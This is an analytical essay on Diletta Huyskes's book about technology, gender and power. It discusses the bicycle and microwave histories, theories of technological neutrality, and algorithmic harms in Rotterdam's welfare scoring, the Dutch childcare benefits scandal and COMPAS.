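# Diletta Huyskes's "Tecnologia della rivoluzione": technology, feminism and power

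## The book, its author and the ideas it starts from

*Tecnologia della rivoluzione. Progresso e battaglie sociali dal microonde all'intelligenza artificiale* (2024) is the first book by Diletta Huyskes, an Italian researcher who works on the ethics of technology and the social effects of artificial intelligence. Huyskes argues that human choices and compromises shape every invention, that these choices have often excluded women and other groups, and that people could have made them differently.

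Il Saggiatore is the book's publisher. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, announced the book for June 2024 in its profile of Huyskes, and she was presenting it in Turin by the middle of that month. The newitalianbooks listing, *Tecnologia della rivoluzione* (2024), is aimed at readers and publishers abroad and gives a length of 248 pages and a price of 19 euros. Il Saggiatore (2024) included the book among the highlights of its foreign rights catalogue, under the English title *Technology of Revolution: Progress and Social Battles, from the Microwave to AI*. Il Saggiatore (2025) still listed it in the autumn catalogue.

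The publisher's synopsis opens in the present with Sara, an unemployed single mother and immigrant who is given a high risk score by her government's mathematical model. A risk score is a number computed from a person's recorded characteristics and meant to predict behaviour such as fraud. The synopsis then turns to the past, with the claim that every invention "from the bicycle to the microwave" results from choices and values. Ciro Cattuto, who circulated the invitation to the Turin presentation in Nexa's *OGR talks*, called the book a genealogy of technologies that leads up to the decisions behind today's automated systems. Startupbusiness' *Revolution technology, innovation and humanity* describes it as a collection of reflections, quotations and concrete cases, which sounds more like an essay than a research monograph. According to a line the review quotes from the concluding chapter,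 innovation is "like living in someone else's dreams" where only a small and unrepresentative group does the imagining.

### From philosophy to public algorithms

Huyskes came to technology from philosophy. According to the CV posted online by her doctoral school, NASP, she completed a bachelor's degree at the University of Milan in 2018, with a thesis on Gilles Deleuze's reading of Nietzsche, and a master's at Leiden in 2020. By then she was also writing freelance for La Repubblica, Wired and other outlets. She spent most of 2021 at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, where she worked on the handling of data during the pandemic and then on data ethics.

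Several of the book's ideas can be traced to Huyskes's master's thesis, *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* (Huyskes 2020), which takes its title from a poem by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini about systems that fail to recognise Black women's faces. The thesis examines how automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, affects women. Its first chapter explains how such systems work and why they are hard to inspect, then turns to the law. Huyskes sides with the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires only a general description, in advance, of how a system works, not an explanation of why it turned down a particular person. Many commentators believed the regulation gave people a right to that explanation. Huyskes adds that the relevant article covers only decisions taken "solely" by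 machine, so a firm can escape it by putting a human somewhere in the process.

In the second chapter she describes how bias can enter a system as people build and use it. It can come from the training data, the choice of which characteristics to record, the weights developers give to variables, or people who trust the output too much. It can also enter when an organisation uses a system for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Her main example is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. Engineers trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and it favoured men.

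From this she draws a very broad conclusion, that bias of any kind is "always the consequence of a choice". One of her own examples is hard to reconcile with this. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, with explicitly gender-neutral targeting, and over 20% more men than women saw it. The conclusion holds only if letting a system run without checking whom it reaches counts as a choice. Huyskes does count omissions, writing that in an age of abundant data, leaving out women's experience is a choice and no longer a lack of means. That is defensible, but it changes the meaning of "choice" from "someone decided this" to "someone could have decided otherwise". The publisher's phrase for the book, "precise choices", suggests the first meaning, while much of the historical argument requires only the second.

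Besides her research, Huyskes heads advocacy and policy at Privacy Network, an Italian digital rights association. She has held the post since 2019 according to CPDP, or since February 2020 according to her CV. There she launched and coordinates what Nexa's notice calls the first national observatory of the algorithms that Italian public bodies use in services to citizens. In 2023 she co-founded Immanence, which assesses the risks and social impacts of digital technologies for public and private organisations and offers remedies. Immanence is a *società benefit*, the Italian legal form for a company that pursues a stated public benefit as well as profit.

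So Immanence has a commercial stake in the argument. If harm comes from design choices that could have gone another way, organisations have good reason to examine those choices before they put a system into use, and Immanence sells that examination. In an interview for Fondazione Bassetti's *What we really need is the "Technology of the Revolution"* (2024), Huyskes agreed that the firms that design technology are "the most important subjects" for her message. Three years before the company existed, she was already asking in her thesis for an "ex ante check" on whether data are fit for a decision. Her recommendations on assessment still come from a supplier, which is a reason to read them with that interest in mind.

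Huyskes published the book while she was a doctoral student in sociology at Milan. She finished her doctorate the following spring with a dissertation, *Constructing Automated Societies* (2025), on automated public services in Italy and the Netherlands. She is now a postdoctoral researcher on the project "Towards a Decolonized Artificial Intelligence" at PHILTECH, the University of Milan's Centre for Philosophy and Technology. According to her profile there, her background is in hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), gender and technology studies, and social constructivism.

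### Neutrality, determinism and constructivism

The neutrality thesis is the view that a technology carries no values of its own and that only its users make it good or bad. A tailor can cut cloth with scissors and a murderer can kill with them, and on this view the credit or blame belongs entirely to the person using them.

In *L'illusione della neutralità*, the Italian newsletter writer evalosapeva, who introduced Huyskes at a reading in Genoa, uses the example of scissors to argue against the neutrality thesis. About one person in ten is left-handed, and ordinary scissors work badly in the left hand, so their shape favours one group of users before anyone decides what to cut. In a mostly left-handed society, she adds, the usual pair would probably be the mirror image of ours. She also imagines a state that sends left-handed children to separate schools, where scissors would become an instrument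 of power over a minority. A defender of neutrality can reply that the scissors are the same in this second case and only the society around them has changed. The argument about shape is the better objection because it concerns the object itself.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. A shopper is thinking like a determinist if they see that self-service tills have replaced the cashiers and accept the change as inevitable.

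Huyskes's newsletter, *Resistere all'inevitabile* ("Resisting the inevitable"), takes its name from her opposition to technological determinism. In its description, which Reletter reprints, she writes that technologies and artificial intelligences "were never inevitable". Her interviewer at Fondazione Bassetti reports the same message from the book. The reviewer at Startupbusiness puts it more cautiously, saying that it is useless to think of stopping technological progress but that people can try to make it good for everyone. This version is still quite deterministic, because it assumes that progress will come regardless and that society can influence only its direction. That concession may be the reviewer's and not Huyskes's. The difference matters because a group that a technology harms may want to refuse it altogether, not just improve it.

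Social constructivism is the view that social groups, their interests and their negotiations shape what a technology becomes. A constructivist would ask who took part in making the self-service till. The participants might include a supermarket chain that wanted a smaller wage bill, a manufacturer with a scanner to sell, a cashiers' union, and some older customers who complained until the shop kept one staffed lane open. On this view, the till is a compromise among these groups and would have turned out differently if other groups had been involved.

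These positions are easy to conflate, and Huyskes did so in 2020. She defined neutrality as the belief that artefacts are neutral and objective when they are created, and that society then bends their use. She said this implies that every instrument is "autonomous, self-regulating and completely decontextualized from society", but it doesn't. Most people probably think of a hammer as neutral, yet nobody thinks it is self-regulating. Someone can believe that an object has no values in it and that people are wholly free to decide whether to make or buy it. Someone can also believe, just as coherently, that self-service tills carry a value, the saving of labour, and that no one can stop their spread. An argument against neutrality is therefore not an argument against determinism, or vice versa.

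Constructivism conflicts with determinism, at least in its strong form. But rejecting determinism does not commit anyone to constructivism, because an accident, the price of a material or one obstinate engineer can settle a design without any bargaining between groups. Constructivism also does not refute neutrality by itself, since groups could in principle negotiate a design that serves everyone equally well. Showing that a particular technology works against women, and not only that people shaped it, requires evidence about who had a say in its design and how the result affected those who had none.

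In the thesis, Huyskes makes that step with a concept from the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg. He defines a "technical code" as a criterion that selects among workable designs according to a social goal and then realises that goal in the design. If engineers could build the till in several workable ways and the chain picks the one that saves the most staff time, that goal becomes part of the machine. Anyone who then asks why the till is built that way will hear that it is the efficient solution. Feenberg calls this a code because the social reason is hidden in the technical one. The concept explains how a negotiated object can come to look neutral. It doesn't imply that the goal was bad, and Feenberg's own examples of widely valued goals include health as well as profit.

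Lawyers use the word "neutral" in another sense. Under a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation, protection should be "technologically neutral", meaning that it should not depend on the techniques a company uses. Huyskes reads this as a legacy of the neutrality thesis. The connection is weak, because a legislator could be convinced that profiling software is full of values and still want a rule that no firm can escape by changing its software. Her stronger objection to the recital is that rules written for every technique become so general that courts and citizens struggle to apply them.

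### The feminist authors

When Huyskes took up constructivism, its proponents had written little about the people whom technologies affect. In her thesis she takes up the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1993 criticism that constructivists explain how an artefact came about but neglect how it affects people's sense of self and the distribution of power. Two years later, Rosalind Gill and Keith Grint made a similar point about gender, arguing that constructivists focused so closely on design that they overlooked women. The method makes this likely, because a researcher who studies the groups that negotiated over a design will find few women if few took part.

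Feminist technology studies, the research on how gender relations and technologies shape each other, addresses this gap. Huyskes traces the field to the second wave of feminism in the 1970s and 1980s and says it consolidated in the 1990s. She also writes that it began as a response to constructivism, but this fits the dates badly, because the constructivist works that Huyskes (2025) relies on in *The Machinery of Government*, by Bruno Latour and by Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch, are from 1987. More probably, the two fields developed side by side and the debate between them came later. Gill and Grint counted the relation between feminism and constructivism among the major theoretical debates of the 1990s.

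The publisher credits the book with rediscovering feminist work of this kind. The English synopsis in uklitag's *Technology of Revolutions* dates that work "between the 1970s and the 2000s" but gives no names. The best guide to the names is Huyskes's academic writing, where the leading figures are Cynthia Cockburn, Judy Wajcman and Donna Haraway, which suggests that they appear in the book too. The works of theirs that she cites in her thesis start in 1983, so the book presumably also covers earlier authors.

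Cockburn, in studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, and Wajcman, in a 1991 book, asked why women are so often distant from technology. They rejected the answer that women lack aptitude or interest. They argued that this distance came from a long history in which societies had built up technology as something male. Wajcman later added that influence runs both ways. In her view, gender relations take material form in machines, and people's ideas of masculinity and femininity get part of their meaning from the machines they work with. Wajcman is probably the most relevant of the three to the book. Huyskes began her doctorate under the title "Technofeminism in practice". In the abstract printed in NASP's *Students Cohorts*, she took the term "technofeminism" from Wajcman, who had used it in 2004 to sum up and criticise the earlier approaches.

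Haraway rejected the ideal of a view from nowhere. She argued that people always know things from a particular position, and that they can make rational claims only if they admit this partiality. Huyskes applies this idea to algorithms. A system's effects depend on who is subject to it, so a verdict on it "once for all and for everyone" will be wrong for some people.

Huyskes also uses Haraway to criticise some of the early feminists. She objects that those who saw technology as entirely patriarchal could not analyse the specific nature of any one technology or the reasons it exists, because they had already decided on their answer. Their view also left women with little to do except keep their distance from technology. Huyskes instead assumes that technology is not inherently patriarchal, which allows her to say that people could have built it differently and still can. But this assumption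 means that she can't infer from the general history of male power that a given machine excludes women, and has to show it for each machine separately.

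## Why Huyskes says technology is not neutral: the bicycle and the microwave

The bicycle and the microwave are the two older machines that descriptions of the book mention most often. Huyskes uses them to argue that technology is not neutral. Her argument has roughly five steps:

1. Engineers could have built the machine in more than one workable way.
2. Particular people chose among the possibilities.
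3. Their choices suited some users better than others.
4. The finished machine therefore carries social values.
5. It was therefore not inevitable, and people can change it.

The order and the two uses of "therefore" are a reconstruction. Huyskes does claim that technologies were never inevitable, but the "precise choices" come from the publisher's synopsis on newitalianbooks. She also makes the claim about users, though most clearly outside the book. In *Prefazione*, her preface to a book by Alessandro Isidoro Re, she writes that societies treat men as the standard subject and design every invention around them. Products then work badly for women, or don't work at all.

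The step from there to "the machine carries social values" is the least explicit. The publisher mentions values only as part of how people make an invention, and values can influence how a thing is made without staying in it, as when a baker makes bread out of love for her children. Huyskes comes closest to the stronger claim in the interview with Fondazione Bassetti, where she says that software such as ChatGPT "reproduces and amplifies status", including discrimination.

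The last step combines two claims, that a technology is not inevitable and that people can change it. The first follows from the existence of alternatives, whether or not the technology carries any values, but the second doesn't, because alternatives can disappear. Wajcman (2004), in *TechnoFeminism*, gives the example of the refrigerator. Buyers could once choose between gas and electric models that worked equally well, but General Electric had the money to develop and market the electric one and the makers of gas refrigerators did not. After that, each sale makes the next one more likely, since engineers improve the version that people already buy. Changing a design fifty years later can be very expensive, even if there were alternatives at the start.

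### Three meanings of "not neutral"

Someone who calls a technology "not neutral" may mean that social choices shaped it, that it affects groups unequally, or that its makers intended to exclude somebody. These claims need different evidence. To show social shaping, a historian has to find the alternatives and explain why one was adopted. Showing unequal effects requires comparing users, and showing intent requires some record of what the makers wanted.

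A technology's effects can differ from what its makers intended. Wajcman summarises David Noble's study of automatic machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers could use "record playback", in which the machine repeated a skilled machinist's movements, or "numerical control", in which it followed a mathematical programme written by a technician. Suppliers, technologists and aerospace managers deliberately suppressed record playback because they wanted to rely less on unionised craft workers. They then found that they still needed skilled machinists to run the numerically controlled machines, so power shifted much less than they had intended.

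The political theorist Langdon Winner held that people can design technologies "consciously or unconsciously" to open some social options and close others, according to the summary by MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) in *Introductory essay*. In the Bassetti article, the interviewer is less careful, opening with the claim that bicycles and artificial intelligence discriminate and that somebody designed them to do so, which implies intent. In the statements the interviewer quotes, Huyskes talks about unrepresentative data and software that reproduces existing inequalities, neither of which requires anyone to have wanted the result.

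### The bicycle

Huyskes starts the book with the bicycle, according to Fondazione Bassetti, whose interviewer adds that it was certainly not designed at first for women. That is true of the high-wheeler, the usual bicycle of the 1870s and early 1880s. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Makers therefore built the front wheel as large as a rider's legs allowed. The rider sat almost on top of it and could easily pitch over the handlebars. evalosapeva compares getting on a bicycle in those years to an extreme sport. It was close to impossible in the long, heavy skirts that convention required women to wear.

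In the mid-1880s makers began to sell the safety bicycle, which had two wheels of similar size and a chain to the rear one. Its gearing made the giant wheel unnecessary, so the rider could sit near the ground. Women could mount it in the enormous skirts of the period and even pedal in a corset made for the purpose, though evalosapeva doubts that this was as easy as the advertisers claimed. Cycling also brought back bloomers, the loose trousers that American campaigners for women's rights had adopted in the middle of the century. Many women cyclists avoided them because they looked like a political statement. Some wore divided or calf-length skirts instead, or hid the bloomers under a knee-length skirt. Critics feared that the bicycle would corrupt women's innocence, but the suffragist Susan B. Anthony wrote that it had done more for women's emancipation than anything else in the world.

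The bicycle's makers did not first design it for women, but it still widened women's freedom. The first point is about the origin of the high-wheeler, and the second is about the effects of the safety bicycle. Both could be true even of a single model, since a machine often benefits people its maker did not have in mind.

The velocipedes of the 1860s had much smaller front wheels, and makers could have gone on improving these slow, low machines. They needed a big wheel only for speed, because engineers did not yet have a dependable chain drive. A determinist could fairly object to the first half of this story that perhaps women had to wait for the technology and nobody's choices had much to do with it, but this assumes that a bicycle should be fast. Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch, who made the bicycle a standard case in constructivist research, pointed out that different groups saw the high-wheeler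 as practically two different machines. Athletic young men used it to show off their nerve, and the danger was part of the appeal, while women and older men saw it as unsafe. As long as the young men were the main customers, makers had little reason to treat the danger as a fault.

This is good evidence that society shapes technology and that technology affects people unequally. It is not evidence that anyone wanted to keep women off bicycles. The wheel kept women off only in combination with the rules about dress, and a woman in trousers would have faced roughly the same difficulty as a man.

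Anthony's praise also needs some caution, because it credits a machine with a social change. MacKenzie and Wajcman discuss a similar claim by the historian Lynn White, who argued that the stirrup produced feudalism by making it possible to fight effectively on horseback. They reply that it may have done so among the Franks but did not in Anglo-Saxon England, where social conditions were different. By the same reasoning, the safety bicycle probably did most for women who already had some money and free time and lived where a women's movement was questioning the rules.

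### The microwave

evalosapeva reports that Huyskes discusses the history of the microwave at length. The account below comes from other research on gender and the microwave, so Huyskes may tell parts of it differently. The main study, Cockburn and Ormrod's *Gender and technology in the making* (1993), follows the oven in Britain from the design office to the factory, the shop and the home.

The microwave oven came out of military radar. Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American defence contractor Raytheon, worked on magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves for radar sets. In the popular story, he noticed in 1945 that a chocolate bar had melted in his pocket. *The Greatest Discovery Since Fire*, in Invention & Technology, warns that such stories leave out most of the research. According to Harvey (2026), in *The Massive Microwave Oven and Other Home Appliance Firsts*, the first commercial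 model, the Radarange, followed in 1947, and the manufacturer Amana brought out a countertop version in 1967. Between those dates, Wajcman writes, engineers developed the technology to prepare food on US navy submarines. The first home models cost about 500 dollars. By 1975 Americans were buying more microwave ovens than gas ovens, according to Marsh (2022) in *Always Break Yolks*.

According to Wajcman, when manufacturers began making microwaves for the home, they imagined the user as a man, especially a single man, who wanted to reheat prepared food. Shops therefore sold the microwave next to televisions and hi-fi sets as a "brown good", the trade's term for leisure equipment. Too few of these men bought it, so manufacturers and shops changed the product and aimed it at housewives who still wanted to cook. It became a "white good", sold alongside washing machines and fridges. The men who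 designed it had not foreseen how women would use it.

A Vice article that draws on an email from Cockburn gives a different account of the early customers. It says that early producers spent heavily on marketing to women because buyers found the oven complicated and possibly dangerous. The advertisements showed smart housewives taking roasts out of the oven, and later promised working mothers a baked potato in five minutes. The two accounts may describe different countries, since the advertisements are American and "brown goods" and "white goods" are British retail terms. If American firms aimed at housewives from the beginning, the story of women taking over a man's gadget isn't true of the United States.

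Cockburn and Ormrod argue that the oven lost status as it moved towards women, a finding that doesn't depend on the single men. It began as advanced masculine engineering, was sold in shops as a "family" product and ended up among the humble kitchen appliances, though with "just a whiff of aftershave". Jobs were also divided by gender. Cockburn told Vice that men managed, engineered, designed and repaired the ovens, and had the authority of experts when they sold them. Firms valued women for their knowledge of home economics and as friendly sales assistants who would not intimidate women customers with technology. Making a microwave took knowledge of both magnetrons and cooking, but people treated only the first as technical.

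When Vice asked whether the microwave had improved American women's quality of life, Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology, answered "No. Zero." At a trade show in the 1970s, a salesman had promised her that the microwave and frozen food would revolutionise the American kitchen. In practice, she said, people found it a nuisance to keep taking the food out to stir it, many dishes tasted terrible, and most households just reheated things. If she and Wajcman are both right, the makers correctly predicted how the oven would be used but were wrong to expect that bachelors would be the customers. Cowan's answer is one historian's judgement in an interview, however, and someone who comes home late and reheats dinner in three minutes might disagree.

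The microwave is strong evidence for social shaping, stronger than the bicycle, because makers and shops redefined it for a different user within a few decades. It is weaker evidence for unequal effects, because the inequality that Cockburn and Ormrod describe is mostly in the jobs and prestige around the oven, which a woman can use as easily as a man. Makers who overlooked women as customers did not intend to exclude them, and they marketed to women as soon as it was profitable.

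### Harm without intent

The scissors from evalosapeva's newsletter are a useful test of the argument, because nobody suspects toolmakers of hostility to left-handed people. The first difficulty is the idea that particular people chose the design. Probably no one ever considered both shapes and picked one. Right-handed smiths made scissors that worked in their own hands, for customers who were mostly like them, and later makers copied the pattern.

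No single pair of scissors can fully suit both hands, because the blades have to overlap one way or the other. Since any pair will disadvantage somebody, the disadvantage alone doesn't show that the maker chose badly. The fair remedy is to make both kinds, and then the interesting questions are whether the shop and the school stock left-handed scissors and whether those cost more.

Photographic film shows a similar lack of intent but is much more objectionable. Wajcman reports Richard Dyer's research on the experiments with film chemistry, apertures, developing times and artificial light that began in the mid-nineteenth century. The experimenters assumed that their task was to make white faces look right. These practices were well established by the time cinema arrived, and when Black and white actors appeared in the same shot, the Black actors usually came out badly. This could happen without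 anyone wanting it, but the experimenters, unlike the smiths, could have tested one product on more kinds of people. Huyskes describes the same mistake in her preface, where one group becomes the standard for everybody. This suggests that her argument works best as a charge of neglect, which requires her to show that makers had a better option within reach, but not to prove what they wanted.

### Can a machine carry values?

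The American philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality thesis before Huyskes's book appeared, and his argument is compatible with nearly all of this history. He argues that only people have values, because to value something is to prefer it and to be moved to act by that preference, and an oven has no preferences. Winner's best-known example is the New York builder Robert Moses, who Winner claimed designed roads to help some kinds of people travel and to hinder others. Historians dispute the story, but even if it is true, an inspector could measure the height of one of Moses's bridges but would have to study Moses to find a prejudice. Pitt also points out that many people with different values contribute to any artefact. If the microwave carries values, it is hard to say whether they are the navy's, the engineers', the retailers' or the housewives'.

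Corlann Gee Bush had already tried to answer the neutral-tool view in *Women and the Assessment of Tech* (1983). She concedes that a person can use any given gun to commit murder or to shoot a grouse for supper. But she argues that guns as a class are for killing in a way that hammers and ice picks are not, although people have killed with those too. She uses "valence", by analogy with an atom's electric charge, to mean a technology's tendency to push behaviour in a predictable direction, whatever a particular user wants. In her view, television draws people in the same room away from conversation, and microwave ovens separate people, whereas campfires bring them together. This is a good reason to stop judging tools one user at a time. It doesn't refute Pitt, though, because something can tend to produce an effect without embodying a value, just as an icy pavement tends to make people fall.

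Constructivists have a better reply, which is that whether a machine works depends on somebody's standard. Wajcman makes this point against the view that an oven or a missile simply works and people then decide what to do with it. She cites Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles, in which no single test of accuracy satisfied everyone involved, because each test relied on assumptions about how closely a peacetime launch resembles a wartime one. Similarly, the high-wheeler was fast, but most adults could not ride it safely, so whether it worked well depended on which test was applied. Wajcman says technical reasons matter a great deal, but someone still has to explain why one of them seemed decisive.

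This reply shows that values affect how people judge a machine as well as how they use it, but it doesn't show that those values stay in the machine. The constructivists' own idea of "interpretative flexibility" suggests that they often don't, since it holds that different groups can understand the same technology in very different ways and that users can radically change what it is for. If shops and housewives could turn the bachelor's gadget into a family appliance, the original values were not very firmly fixed in it. Scissors are less flexible, because a right-handed pair will cut badly for a left-handed child however she interprets it.

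Huyskes's argument probably doesn't need the claim that machines themselves contain values. If alternatives existed, people chose among them and the result served some users worse than others, we already have a reason to ask who chose and to design differently. Pitt's argument also doesn't support the other half of the neutrality thesis, that only users make a technology good or bad. If values belong to people, they belong to designers and managers as much as to users. Huyskes told Fondazione Bassetti something very similar, that responsibility lies with those who control the tools and not with the end users.

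## Automated decisions, generative AI and the changes Huyskes asks for

### Sara's score

The Sara in the publisher's synopsis is almost certainly not a real person. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), produced with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, uses an invented single mother of two called Sara to show how the city of Rotterdam scored people on welfare for fraud risk. This Sara has left her job to look after a sick son, has recently separated and runs out of money before the end of the month. WIRED doesn't describe her as a migrant, but its other invented case, Yusef, came from Iraq, and the synopsis seems to merge the two. Huyskes knew the investigation well, since *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) draws on technical documents that Lighthouse Reports had obtained. There were also real women in Sara's position.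 In a companion article, WIRED reported on Imane, a single mother, and found that the model rated single mothers as especially high risk.

A risk score can make someone a suspect because of a combination of ordinary facts. Suppose a city gives every welfare recipient 20 points and investigates anyone who reaches 75. It adds 10 points for being a woman, 15 for raising children alone, 15 for unpaid bills and 20 for weak Dutch. A woman with all four characteristics has 80 points, so an inspector visits her. If she spoke fluent Dutch, she would have 60 and would not be investigated. None of the four characteristics is an offence, and none would bring her near the threshold by itself.

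WIRED did something similar with Rotterdam's real model. The reporters started with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in the city, who ranked 16,815th of about 30,000 recipients, and changed it step by step until it matched Sara's. Recipients with a rank number above roughly 27,000 were at risk of investigation.

| Change | Places moved towards investigation | New rank |
|---|---|---|
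| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The real model combined 500 decision trees, in which the answer to one question determines the next question. Being a woman could therefore raise one person's score and lower another's, so these steps can't simply be added up like points.

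The consulting firm Accenture built the model, and the city began using it in 2017. Its developers trained it on data about 12,707 people the city had already investigated. Only 52 of them were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised a person's score more than anything else. For caseworkers' written comments, the model registered only whether one existed, so praise counted the same as criticism. By some measures in the city's own evaluation, the model did little better than random selection. Parents were about twice as likely as other people to be placed in the high-risk group. Rotterdam refused to release the data that would show whether parents also broke the rules more often, so the reporters could show that the model rated parents as riskier, but not how much of that difference was unfounded.

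Rotterdam used the model's scores to choose whom to investigate and suspended the model in 2021, so the synopsis overstates the effect when it claims that Sara's characteristics will make her a suspect "for the rest of her life". An investigation could still be humiliating. Inspectors went through one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and questioned her about her private life in front of her children.

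### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A different system played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for the poorest families. It pays in advance and calculates each family's entitlement later, so some parents always have to pay something back.

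The law made this dangerous. According to a case study by the University of Antwerp, it barred officials from considering proportionality, and the highest administrative court repeatedly upheld that reading. A parent who had forgotten a signature could have to repay everything, on average 27,500 to 30,000 euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that once officials had labelled someone a fraudster, they treated any debt above 3,000 euros as deliberate or grossly negligent by default, which ruled out repayment in instalments. The tax authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to seize as much as possible.

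In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced the "risk classification model", which scored applications for childcare benefits for the risk of errors. A high score stopped the payments and sent the case to an official, who could see the score but not the reasons for it. One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The Dutch data protection authority tested the model with pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except for nationality, and the model rated the non-Dutch applicant as the higher risk. This is algorithmic discrimination, in which a system's data, design or use systematically disadvantages a social group.

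Officials had already decided to investigate all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country after suspicions arose about roughly a hundred of them. The Antwerp study argues that the model learned its bias from decisions like this one. Huyskes's word "choices" applies here in the strongest sense, because people decided to record nationality and to use it.

Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. The Antwerp study puts the number of parents at about 35,000 and reports that some killed themselves. People with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for redress, according to a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publications portal, though not every applicant was a victim. Victims received at least 30,000 euros and about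 40,400 on average. The total was over 1.7 billion euros, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. These payments measure the harm poorly, because most victims received the flat minimum, and by mid-2026 the government was answering questions about possible overcompensation.

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, which seems right. Under a proportionate law, a biased model would still have subjected foreign parents to unfair checks and interrupted payments, but a missing signature would not have cost them 30,000 euros. Under the actual law, officials choosing files by hand would still have ruined many of the people they chose. The model therefore helps to explain who was harmed, but the severity of the harm came mostly from the law. The Antwerp study also describes a second program that searched forms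 for mistakes. It was extremely accurate, which made things worse because the law punished every mistake.

### Reoffending scores in the United States

Fondazione Bassetti's article also mentions American "predictive justice", which supposedly rates Black people as permanently more likely to reoffend. The article names no system, but the best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending for courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, against 24% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants.

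The developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant roughly the same for everyone. About six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, whether they were Black or white.

Both could be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. A tool flags 60 people in the first group, of whom 36 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. A flag is correct 60% of the time in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But the tool wrongly flags 24 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 48%, and only 8 of the 70 in the second, or 11%. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives across them.

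Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because mathematics can't determine it. The need for this decision supports Huyskes's view of design better than the article's description does. COMPAS did not take race as an input, and it gave many Black defendants low scores. The records also count only the offences that police detect, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood can make its residents look more dangerous.

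### Who answers for a machine's decision

Huyskes told Fondazione Bassetti that the whole history of innovation has encouraged people to believe that handing a task to a machine relieves humans of responsibility. Startupbusiness finds the same warning in the book and sums up the attitude as "the computer says no".

The Dutch officials who could not see the reasons for a score are a good example. But the tax authorities also refused to tell parents which document was missing, and that refusal can be explained without an algorithm. Judges and officials cited the law to justify themselves, just as others cite a computer. In her 2025 dissertation, Huyskes concludes that officials in Italy and the Netherlands increasingly defer responsibility to automated systems. Her article on Italy from the same year is subtler. Most of the Italian systems are simple rules in code that a competent person could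 explain, and she argues that institutions were opaque before they automated anything and that talk of mysterious algorithms gives them an excuse. This account, which treats automation more as an excuse than a cause, fits the Dutch evidence better.

Her other claim, as Startupbusiness reports it, is that a technology's errors can affect a very large number of people, whereas a human's normally don't, unless that human is something like a head of state. This exception is too narrow, because anyone who writes a general rule can affect as many people. People decided to investigate 6,047 parents without using software. She is right that a prejudiced caseworker can harm only the people in their own files, while a model repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it. But a shared model's mistakes are also easier to detect, because it can be tested in ways a caseworker can't. WIRED could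 run Rotterdam's model on more than 12,700 people and change one characteristic at a time.

### Housework in generated images

Startupbusiness reports an example from the book about generative AI. Someone who asks an image generator for a person doing household chores will get a woman, perhaps not white, in a kitchen. The reviewer adds that, according to statistics in the book, just as many men do these chores.

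Official figures contradict this, at least for ordinary housework. In recent rounds of the American Time Use Survey, a little over a fifth of men and nearly half of women did cleaning or laundry on an average day. Italy is probably no closer to equality. In a 2016 European survey, about one in five Italian men said they cooked or did housework every day, compared with four in five women. The book's figure may use a broader definition of housework. With gardening, repairs and household paperwork included, about seven in ten American men and more than eight in ten women do some on an average day. The reviewer may also have misread the book.

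The example works without the statistic. On the American figures, about two in three people doing housework on a given day are women, so a generator that always draws a woman exaggerates a real difference. Leander Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five leading models with 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday life. The images reproduced common stereotypes about household roles, with women mostly in caring scenes and men in technical or physical work. Companies replace such models quickly, so the result may not hold for the generators of late 2026. The mix of people in generated images is also partly a design decision. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, with the bad result that in early 2024 it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people.

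### The remedies

In the Fondazione Bassetti interview, Huyskes asks people to treat programming any algorithm as a political act. She says designers should consider a system's effects on society before it goes into use and adjust the data, the indicators and their weights accordingly. She wants teams of different specialists, because engineers tend to judge a system by its statistics and overlook what she calls "social efficiency". She also says citizens should take part in the decisions, and organised groups should demand this.

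Huyskes's own research on Italy suggests that the political choice is often made when software is bought rather than when it is programmed. She approached 35 people for interviews and only 14 agreed. Several described public bodies that buy software because a supplier suggests it and may not know that it contains an algorithm. One government agency answered an information request by saying that it did not use algorithms, "only computer systems". Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, similarly argues that public servants underestimate their influence on these systems as long as they don't think of themselves as designers. Mixed teams in the Italian administration would need more engineers. A former employee of the social security agency told Huyskes that the administration hires lawyers and economists, not computer scientists.

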